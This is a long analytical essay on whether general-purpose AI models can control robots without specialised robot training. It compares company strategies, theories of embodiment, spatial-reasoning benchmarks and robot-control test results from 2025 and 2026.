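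The evidence for the fourth premise is the most interesting because OpenAI didn't plan for it. As late as January 2026 the company was paying for robot recordings and expected to need video models, which suggests that its leaders were not confident that general ability alone would produce robot skill. Astra then did better than they had assumed. This evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on the laboratory's recordings, since some of the skill would then have come from robot data. Astra's best results also come from simulation, and people who work on robots told 宋 that GPT models help but are far from replacing specialised ones. Many of those people build specialised models themselves, so their doubts are weaker evidence against the premise than the failures at plugs and other tight fits.

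宋 also points out that the success of the 2020 decision does not prove the 2026 one right. The 2020 decision was to leave a field where progress was slow, whereas the 2026 decision rests on the assumption that progress in that field will now come from elsewhere.

A laboratory could build good language models without giving up robotics. Google worked on both throughout, as SayCan and RT-2 show, and is still one of the leading developers of general-purpose models. Google could afford this more easily than OpenAI could in 2020. The premises are about where to spend scarce money first, so they matter less to a company with plenty of it.

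### What other companies are betting on

Google DeepMind combines a general reasoner with a model trained on robot movements. On 10 November 2026 it published the results of a trial in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Germany and Hungary, in which a humanoid robot took metal brackets from a bin and sorted them into containers in production order. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the task, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Google also used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to help build simulations and analyse failures. The trial covered one task, and Google did not publish the running costs or the failure rate over long periods.

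There are two common reasons for keeping a specialised model. Коммерсантъ's *OpenAI распустила команду робототехники и сделала ставку на GPT* (2026) notes that a small one can run on the robot's own computer, whereas a large model in a data centre is slow to respond and needs a constant connection. The second reason is that companies working on factory floors gather data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce, as MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake has said, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026). The data argument seems more durable, because faster chips and smaller general-purpose models could reduce the delay but would not provide data on how a particular factory's parts stick or slip.

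Nvidia is trying to reduce the data and time this kind of adaptation takes. It sells chips and software to robot developers and trains its own robot model, GR00T. The version released in November 2026 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks for which it had no training on the robot in question. Nvidia then added five demonstrations per task, which amounted to under three minutes of robot data, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single graphics card. The success rate rose to 95%. If that holds up outside Nvidia's own tests, a factory could adapt a robot in an afternoon, and the overall shortage of robot data would affect the factory less. Nvidia loses little if OpenAI is right, because general-purpose models run on its chips too.

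Anthropic's published results support direct control. On 9 November, Anthropic showed Claude Fable 5.2 using a robot arm to solve a Rubik's cube, twist bottle caps and paint. In the company's own simulated tests, the model succeeded more than twice as often as the previous version. One would expect a jump that large between consecutive versions if robot control improves along with general ability, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused the improvement.

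The Chinese language-model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have also started to hire for robotics. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that they were recruiting researchers to build models that help robots understand their surroundings and act. Moonshot already has a small team working on this, according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026). Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, expects large language models to become more general and extend to the physical world, which is a cognition-first view.

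DeepSeek's advertisements come closer to a physical-first view. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) reports that the company calls the ability to understand and change the physical world a key step toward AGI, and says AGI will never stop at text. The company has been more cautious in its spending. In August it bought about $21 million of shares in Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, and the two companies agreed to work together on AI for humanoids. *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising $8 billion that month, so the stake equalled about a quarter of one per cent of that amount.

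The Chinese companies have many possible partners nearby. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (2026) cites official figures showing that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the total for the year may exceed 100,000. Robot makers mostly focus on keeping their own machines running reliably, which leaves room for a model that works on many kinds of robot. But DeepSeek's arrangement with Unitree resembles the one between OpenAI and Figure, which lasted a year. Unitree already trains its own model on about 2,500 hours of data from real robots, and it also uses GPT-6. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough.

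Figure has gone furthest in the other direction since it stopped working with OpenAI, developing the robot and the model together. It has arranged to use up to 100,000 graphics chips for training. Tesla, which announced its Optimus humanoid in 2021 and showed a prototype a year later, also makes its own robots. Owning the robots gives such companies recordings that no outside supplier can get, but they have to pay for hardware and AI research at the same time.

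Skild AI wants to supply one model for any robot. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, argues that the company that puts robots to work first will win, because its robots will generate the data that improves the next model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, reports that Pathak expects robots to spread first in industry and places such as hotels and hospitals, and only later in private homes. Physical Intelligence also depends on earlier robot training. That training accounted for the better results in its household tests, though a newer general-purpose model might do better than the one it used for comparison.

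These strategies lead to different expectations, so later results could count against each of them.

| Company | What it is betting on | What would count against the bet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General-purpose models will supply most of the robot's intelligence, on hardware OpenAI designs | Newer models still fail at tasks involving force and touch unless OpenAI adds large amounts of robot data |
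| Anthropic | Robot control will improve along with general ability | Gains in simulation do not carry over to real robots |
| Google DeepMind | A general reasoner works best with a separate movement model | One general-purpose model does the same factory work at a similar speed and cost |
| Nvidia | Developers will adapt robot models cheaply for each site | General-purpose models work at new sites without any adaptation |
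| DeepSeek and Moonshot | A language-model company can add robot skills and supply many robot makers | Robot makers keep their data and develop their own models, as Figure did |
| Figure and Tesla | The company that makes the robot should also develop its AI | An outside model runs their robots as well as their own does |
| Skild AI | Robots already at work will produce the data for a model that fits any machine | A larger fleet does not improve results on unfamiliar robots |
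| Physical Intelligence | Broad training on robot data is necessary | A general-purpose model without it does as well after the same few hours of demonstrations |

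## Does intelligence need physical experience to keep growing?

DeepSeek says that AGI will never stop at text, but leaves open what else AGI would need. It might need a body, if a mind has to sense and move to understand anything. It might need data about the physical world, which cameras could record without a robot. Or it might need feedback, which means acting and learning from the results.

People often use the word "embodiment" to cover needs for data, feedback and a body. Only the need for a body would require robots. A laboratory could provide data through video, and feedback by connecting its model to a proof checker, a game or a paying customer.

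### Does a mind need a body?

Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that in 1948 Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing every part of a person with machinery, including cameras, microphones and wheels. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to make a machine think, but judged it too slow and impractical. He suggested finding out instead what a brain could do more or less without a body, and proposed five fields for it: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He had doubts about language learning because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. AI without a body has since done well in all five fields.

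Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a much more forceful case for bodies in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). His "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The system must get all its knowledge from sensors rather than typed input, and express all its goals as physical action rather than typed output.

Brooks was attacking the AI of his day, in which programs reasoned about named symbols that people had prepared for them. In one classic puzzle, the program was given boxes, bananas and the fact that the bananas hung overhead, and it planned how a monkey could reach them. Brooks pointed out that a different task, such as deciding whether the bananas were rotten, would need a different description. His own robots did without such descriptions because, as he put it, "the world is its own best model". A robot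 called Allen, for example, needed no map. Its lowest layer of software treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, another layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) gave two reasons why a body is critical. The practical reason is that a researcher with a real robot can't assume away noisy sensors or unreliable movements. The philosophical reason is that a system that defines each symbol only by other symbols never connects them to anything outside itself. Physical contact with the world provides that connection, and without it, Brooks wrote, "everything is random symbols".

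The practical reason still holds for robots. The philosophical one, however, implied that models without bodies would manipulate words without understanding them and would fail on problems that went beyond their training text. That is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs models have produced. A defender of Brooks could reply that the models' grounding comes from the physical experience of the people who wrote the text, but in that case the machine itself doesn't need a body.

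Brooks also considered the objection that symbols were evolution's key invention, so AI could start with them and skip the rest. He answered that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. This was good evidence about mobile robots but weak evidence about mathematics. He accepted that it was an empirical question whether he was right.

### Would video be enough?

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed that a machine should learn mainly by watching the world, as infants seem to. He later estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time.

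The byte count exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun thinks this repetition is useful because it makes the next moment predictable enough to learn from. People blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they reason as well as anyone else, so intelligence can't require a high volume of visual data. They do, however, get plenty of information about space from touch and movement.

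Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who founded World Labs, made a similar case in her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. She called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argued that spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and reason about space, underlies much of human thought. She wants world models that can generate consistent three-dimensional scenes, accept many kinds of input and predict how a scene will change after an action.

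Training a world model requires no human labels, because the video itself shows what happens next. The software hides the next part of a video, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the prediction and what the camera recorded. After millions of corrections, the network must have learned some regularities, such as that unsupported objects fall and that a ball rolling behind a sofa usually comes out the other side.

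Researchers disagree about what the network should predict. Video generators predict the picture itself, which forces them to spend effort on details that nobody could foresee, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun prefers to predict a summary. An encoder E turns the frames so far, x, and the frames that follow, y, into lists of numbers. A predictor P then tries to get from one list to the other, given an action a if there was one. Training reduces the distance

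‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

This lets the encoder omit the leaves. But it also allows a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every frame the same numbers, making the error zero. A common remedy is to compute E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the error doesn't adjust directly.

A machine can plan with such a model by predicting the outcomes of many sequences of actions and choosing the sequence that comes closest to its goal. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements for a robot arm.

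Those 62 hours matter because internet video rarely records the commands that caused a movement, so a model that only watches has trouble distinguishing what an action causes from what usually accompanies it. It may learn that people carry umbrellas on wet days, but it can't open one to test whether umbrellas cause rain. V-JEPA 2 suggests that once a model has watched enough video, it can learn a lot from a small amount of data about actions.

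If LeCun and Li are right, models trained mostly on text should have persistent gaps in their understanding of space and physical change, and training on suitable images or video should reduce them. The leading models of 2026 are a poor test of what text alone can do, since they also learn from images.

### Learning from one's own actions

The best-known case for feedback is the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The essay argues that a system that imitates people will struggle to go beyond what people know. An AI trained on human thought from a time when people explained motion by spirits would have done the same. To reach Newton's physics, it would have had to make predictions and test them against the world.

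They propose that AI agents learn continuously from long streams of their own actions and observations. Rewards should come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate, an exam grade or a company's profit, rather than from a person judging in advance whether an action looks sensible. They warn that an agent otherwise becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Learning from experience doesn't require a robot. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Princeton AI Lab's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* uses block-building puzzles to argue that an agent always has to discover something by trying, because the possible structures are too varied for a designer to teach them all beforehand.

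On this view, AI should have improved fastest in areas where a model can act and get a reliable result back, and slowly in other areas, no matter how much text or computation it had.

### The Goodhart Singularity

This is awkward for the cognition-first route, which relies on automated AI research to produce everything else. Some forecasters expect AI to be vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task within a year of coding being fully automated. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that such an AI could emerge from a data centre that is largely separated from the economy. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that automated researchers would raise their successors' test scores, which would look like progress towards superintelligence from inside the data centre, but that the gains would not carry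 over to medicine, management or weapons design.

Reed begins by arguing that models get good at what they can practise. Developers now build many of the practice environments one at a time. Mechanize, a company that makes them, describes an engineer spending a week on one observed failure in a leading model. Reed says developers wouldn't need to do this if training on some tasks produced general ability.

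For most kinds of work, there is no data that records the steps of doing it. The internet has many descriptions of negotiating, managing and fighting, but they are commentary. Reed makes an exception for code, because the text of a program is the work itself. Claude can write good advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looked good rather than strategies that won.

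Reed argues that even a huge improvement in learning efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant examples to learn from. Reed is responding to the usual objection that future models will learn from far fewer examples.

Another reply is that AI could practise in simulations. Reed thinks AI would struggle to tell whether a simulation was teaching the right lesson, because it would be grading itself on a task it didn't yet understand. This already happens in software, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test built from real repositories. Reed also argues that some information, such as what millions of customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act, so AI can't look it up in advance or get it from a simulator.

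Automated researchers might also invent a method for learning on the job that would let the AI master each field soon after entering it. Reed doubts they could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test them on. The only remaining way forward is slow, expensive deployment in the real world, unless AI companies recreate parts of the economy themselves.

Reed admits that some of this is guesswork. The argument about simulation is convincing for markets and elections, where the outcome depends on preferences that people haven't yet revealed. It is weaker for engineering, because the behavior of a steel beam doesn't depend on preferences and engineers already know most of the equations that govern it. Medicine is in between. A drug's effect on the body doesn't depend on anyone's choices, but nobody knows enough biology to calculate it.

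The isolated data centre is also an unusual case. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers the day it announced the model, so companies can automate research while collecting feedback from users. If Reed is right, progress will therefore be uneven, and slowest in fields where customers won't share their data or results take years.

It doesn't support the physical-first route as such, either. Reed wants AI to act in the world, but expects it to do so mostly through computers for now and through robots later.

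### Which results of 2026 had feedback from the world?

Astra had plenty of feedback in mathematics, but none of it was physical. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Software can often check a proof, so mathematics belongs with Reed's exception for code. Success there doesn't show that the same methods would work in a hospital.

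A better test is to see where one new model improved on the previous one. The scores below come from OpenAI, which reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work at a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what compiled software does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% |
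| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra gained between 15 and 42 points on mathematics, software and scientific computing, but less than five on each of the biology and health tests. Reed's argument predicts roughly this pattern. The tests use different scales and graders, so the gains aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI may simply have put less effort into biology. But if general ability carried over easily, a model that improved this much at scientific computing would probably have gained more in biology too.

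Protein design is less favourable to Reed. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. The models had succeeded outside the data centre, at a task where they could not check the results beforehand. But specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, and such models learn from decades of experimental measurements. The data therefore came from the physical world, much as LeCun would want, but the AI did not have to run the experiments. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine.

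Forecasting is the most interesting case because it covers politics and economics, where Reed expects outside knowledge to be scarce. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. Forecasting does provide feedback from the world, because every question eventually has an answer, and developers can train and test AI systems on thousands of old questions. But the systems could learn by observation to predict how a campaign or company would do, without having to run one.

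This counts against the strongest version of Reed's claim, that only laborious interaction can teach a model about the world. It does not refute the weaker version, because predicting whether a peace deal will hold is much easier to score than negotiating one.

### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

Reed doubted that a model could develop a general ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings without real problems to learn from. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests something close to that ability. The test is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that, to isolate abstract reasoning, the games leave out the cultural knowledge a model would usually rely on.

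The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline more demanding. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

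ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on the non-public games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's announcement compares the higher score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its footnote mentions the extra settings only for Astra. On the public games, the same kind of settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, so part of the apparent jump from Sol to Astra comes from the set-up.

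Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In the standard set-up, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. This fits Silver and Sutton's emphasis on long streams of experience, since an agent that forgets what it learned has to discover it again.

At maximum effort with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI for longer. Astra tracked each game in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did. When it had access to a programming environment, it also wrote programs. In one maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions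 against what happened. In effect, it was building a world model from explicit rules that it could read and correct, rather than training a network on video.

A model without a body had explored unfamiliar surroundings, inferred how they worked and acted on what it learned, which is hard to explain if abstraction depends on first sensing and moving through the physical world. This weakens Reed's claim without refuting it, and leaves Silver and Sutton's intact because the model still had to act in order to learn. The games signal when a level is complete, while most business work has no such signal. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

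### Mazes, floor plans and 3D parts

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about whether models understand physical space. In OpenAI's tests, the game returned each frame as text, and no object in the game had weight or could break.

Astra's best spatial result is 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of three-dimensional computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but with three changes to the test, so that comparison is rough. Computer-aided design is much like writing code, because a program can represent a part as exact dimensions and a sequence of operations, such as drilling a 6-millimetre hole through a plate. A high score doesn't show that a model can predict whether the plate will bend.

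MazeBench shows how a model can solve a spatial problem by turning it into text. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 110 pictures of mazes, from 5 by 5 squares to 20 by 20. GPT-5.5, an older model than Astra, solved 92% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 30% and models from the Claude 4.6 generation solved between 2% and 6%. Models typically copied the picture into a grid of characters and searched it step by step, whereas a person would follow the corridors by eye. This method works for a flat maze with straight walls, but a cluttered kitchen is harder to reduce to a grid.

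Reconstructing a home from photographs is closer to what a robot needs. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws the floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, using about 20 photographs of each. It can keep notes on typical layouts as it goes. The score depends mainly on whether the plan connects the right rooms, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect plan. Astra scored 0.497, up from 0.336 for Sol but below the human score of 0.586. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon tied with people, who had tried only 12 of the apartments.

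Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built to reason for robots, did no better than chance on the same test. This shows that a model built for robots won't necessarily understand an apartment better than one that has only seen pictures. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is an older model, though, so its result doesn't show that robot training is useless for understanding space.

Models showed larger weaknesses on two tests from November 2026. On a Zhejiang University test of predictive spatial reasoning, the best of 21 models scored 58.0%, according to 雷峰网's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*. Princeton's SSoN test involves picking which of four interior photographs comes from a different space. People were right 83.3% of the time and the best model 39.7%, as 杨 (2026) reported in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*. Most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Even when models chose correctly, nearly 30% of their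 explanations made no sense.

LeCun and Li would have predicted gaps like these, and the Princeton researchers also tried to close them. Written hints and standard 3D-reconstruction software helped only a little. With the exact camera parameters, the models did better but still got fewer than half the questions right. Further training on the task, using only photographs and the correct answers, nearly doubled accuracy in rooms the model had never seen.

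## Can a general model control robots without specialised robot training?

Poor spatial understanding would matter less if a model could steer a robot by watching what happens and correcting its mistakes. People learn to do this in hours. Steven Byrnes, in his comment on Inference Magazine's essay, cites this to argue that AI would need no separate robot software after an intelligence explosion.

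But Byrnes establishes the AI's skill partly by definition, arguing that if AIs were no better than people at steering robots, "that was not a true intelligence explosion". AI research could still speed up enormously through systems that are excellent at code and mathematics but bad at steering robots, whether or not we call that an intelligence explosion. The argument therefore needs evidence that AIs get better at steering robots as their other abilities improve, and there was little of that before 2026.

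Google's early systems suggested that a general model could not control robots without specialised training. As Williams notes, SayCan's language model could predict that a placemat would make a poor rag, but it couldn't move an arm to pick up either. RT-2 could control an arm, but only after training on robot demonstrations. In *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola describes the long-common view that language models might help a robot plan, but reacted too slowly and understood space and physical causes too poorly to take full control.

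### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The organisers randomly assigned four to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that couldn't. Each team first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote software to drive it from a laptop, and finally tried to write a program that would make the robot fetch the ball on its own.

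The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim they found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself.

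In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes over three trials, about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. Its predecessor Opus 4.1, working alone the previous summer, had got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

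These were mostly programming tasks, such as reading the camera feed and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. The robot walked behind it and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. The volunteers had also failed to write a program that fetched the ball, but after some practice with the controller they had nudged it back to the starting point, because they could see it drifting and adjust.

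People learned to steer an unfamiliar robot within a day, as Byrnes says. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude could have done the same, because it wrote a program in advance rather than driving the robot live. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware was capable of the task.

### Moving joints and giving directions

A month later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models on several robot bodies. The models' control ranged from setting the force in each motor to sending speeds and directions to walking software that was already trained.

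In one test, models had to use a simulated robot arm to do kitchen chores, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model received pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then specified the gripper's next movement. Each model made 200 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models generally got further before they failed.

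The Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, was harder still, and no model ever got it up from the floor. Balancing it in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but models that skipped their usual reasoning managed only 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.4 commands a second, the robot would miss about 200 corrections between commands. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the model worked out each command. The models still failed, so slowness wasn't the only problem.

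These tests are harder than Byrnes's argument requires. A person with a remote control doesn't set the force in 29 joints either, because the robot's own software keeps it upright. A fairer test is a set of eleven navigation tasks in which models drove a simulated robot dog by sending speeds to ready-made walking software. Mythos Preview again had the best result, 54 out of 100. Models could complete simple tasks but failed when they had to keep track of their position for long.

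Every model that Berman and colleagues tested on a physical robot dog failed to complete one loop of an office hallway. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small bin to the left of the centre mark on its camera image, classified the path as clear and steered the robot into the bin. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards the target's reflection in a glass door. Most people could probably steer a robot around a hallway after a few minutes' practice.

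Anthropic has also worked with Andon Labs on Project Pilot, which tests whether AI can fly a drone and has produced a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

Poor judgement of position explains many of the failures. Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's picture and read off the object and distance at that point. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. A colour-coded depth map of the whole scene made little difference, even though it contained much of the same information. A compass reading helped every model with the robot dog.

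The models also learned from practice. In one task, they had to plan a walk down an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, but on a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. In the kitchen, removing most of the record of earlier moves hardly affected most models' performance, which suggests that they were reacting to the last few steps rather than building up an understanding of the robot as a human operator would.

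Adding a specialised model, a VLA, helped much more. When the VLA proposed each movement and the general-purpose model could accept or change it, success rates were far higher than under direct control. But on standard tasks the VLA did better alone, because the general-purpose models overrode too many good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA couldn't do at all, the strongest general-purpose models sometimes succeeded.

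### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, on 3 September. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at the company, connected it to a cheap robot arm, supplied some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams called the results after five attempts "astonishingly good". A painting chosen for social media is weak evidence of reliability, but large tests soon followed.

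In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 2,100 times on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. At each turn, Astra received pictures from three cameras and the positions of two grippers, then specified where a gripper should go next. Ordinary geometry software converted the answer into joint movements. The researchers used no specialised robot model and gave Astra no extra training.

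Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same controls. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the highest-ranked specialised model.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
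| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. It solved equations with blocks or tiles 40% of the time, while no specialised model ever did. It never inserted the tubes in a rack, which the best specialised model managed 59% of the time. It built a tower 2% of the time, against 79% for the best specialised model, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a task based on mahjong, it could choose the right tile but never completed the move. Astra also had the advantage of a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the testers didn't give the specialised models.

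Astra did better on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains that many robot models do well in simulators mainly because they trained on the same scenes. RoboLab tries to avoid this overlap. Typical instructions are to put the small red cup in a bin, or to pick either the orange or the lime. All the tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, so they favour a model that understands language and hardly test fine handling.

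*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra succeeded at 57.1% of RoboLab attempts with the standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget, compared with 28.0% for the best vision-language-action (VLA) model tested, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Nvidia's Astranomy study also found Astra far ahead of π0.5, but each call to Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5, according to *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

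Specialised models have improved since. By December the best one on Nvidia's leaderboard was Lakeside, at 51.0%, only six points below Astra's result with the standard budget. But AMP1, which Nvidia classes as an agentic language model, led with 86.0%. Its success rate was still 79% on the most complex tasks, compared with 14% for π0.5.

General-purpose models have also done well at controlling physical robot arms. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its own laboratory and is already adding harder tasks. High scores on physical arms by models from two developers make it unlikely that one firm's tuning or a flaw in one simulator explains the progress.

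Other physical tests went badly. Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the trials they kept, Astra seemed to understand the tasks better than it carried them out. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), which covers a wider range of robots, found that Astra was worse at moving an object within a robot hand than controllers trained for that one task. Its attempts to make a robot walk by copying a detailed reference movement remained unreliable after many tries.

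Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test comes closest to the situation Byrnes describes, because it lets models practise briefly. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, can keep only the notes and code it writes, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A person with that much practice could probably load a few dishes into a dishwasher, but the models hardly ever managed it.

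### Do these results show that no robot training is needed?

The results of 5.5% in July, 57.1% in October and 86.0% in December are not directly comparable. The first comes from a different benchmark, and the last from a different kind of system with access to depth measurements. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that studies of single benchmarks give only a partial picture of what Astra can do. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra on RoboDojo is better evidence of improvement, because the tasks, controls and rules were the same.

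Simulators can also hide how slowly a model responds. A RoboDojo attempt ended after 100 calls to the model or a set amount of simulated movement, so Astra lost nothing by thinking for a long time. This makes little difference when the task is to move a block, which would stay still in reality too, but it matters for anything that moves or falls. Astra missed objects on a moving conveyor even though its thinking time didn't count. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator for walking and balancing but not for the kitchen arm, so pausing doesn't explain the arm results.

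The biggest uncertainty is whether Astra was trained on robot data. Before OpenAI merged its robotics researchers into its general research group, it had spent more than a year recording people steering robot arms. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could be true whether or not it used those recordings. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output. Text-only output doesn't rule out robot training, because a model can write movements as numbers, as RT-2 did after its robot training.

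Astra's strengths and weaknesses suggest that robot recordings weren't the main cause of its better control. It is good at equations and unusual instructions but bad at contact and precision, which practice with robot arms should have helped most. Its improvement at three-dimensional design is another possible explanation. However, this evidence is indirect, and some robot data could have helped it with the basics of reaching and grasping.

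Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Claude's progress with the robot dog had come from general scaling, not from a concerted effort on robotics. But they wrote this before Fable 5.2, when Claude models were poor at direct control. So the models known to have been built without a special robotics effort controlled arms badly, and those that control arms well may have had some robot training.

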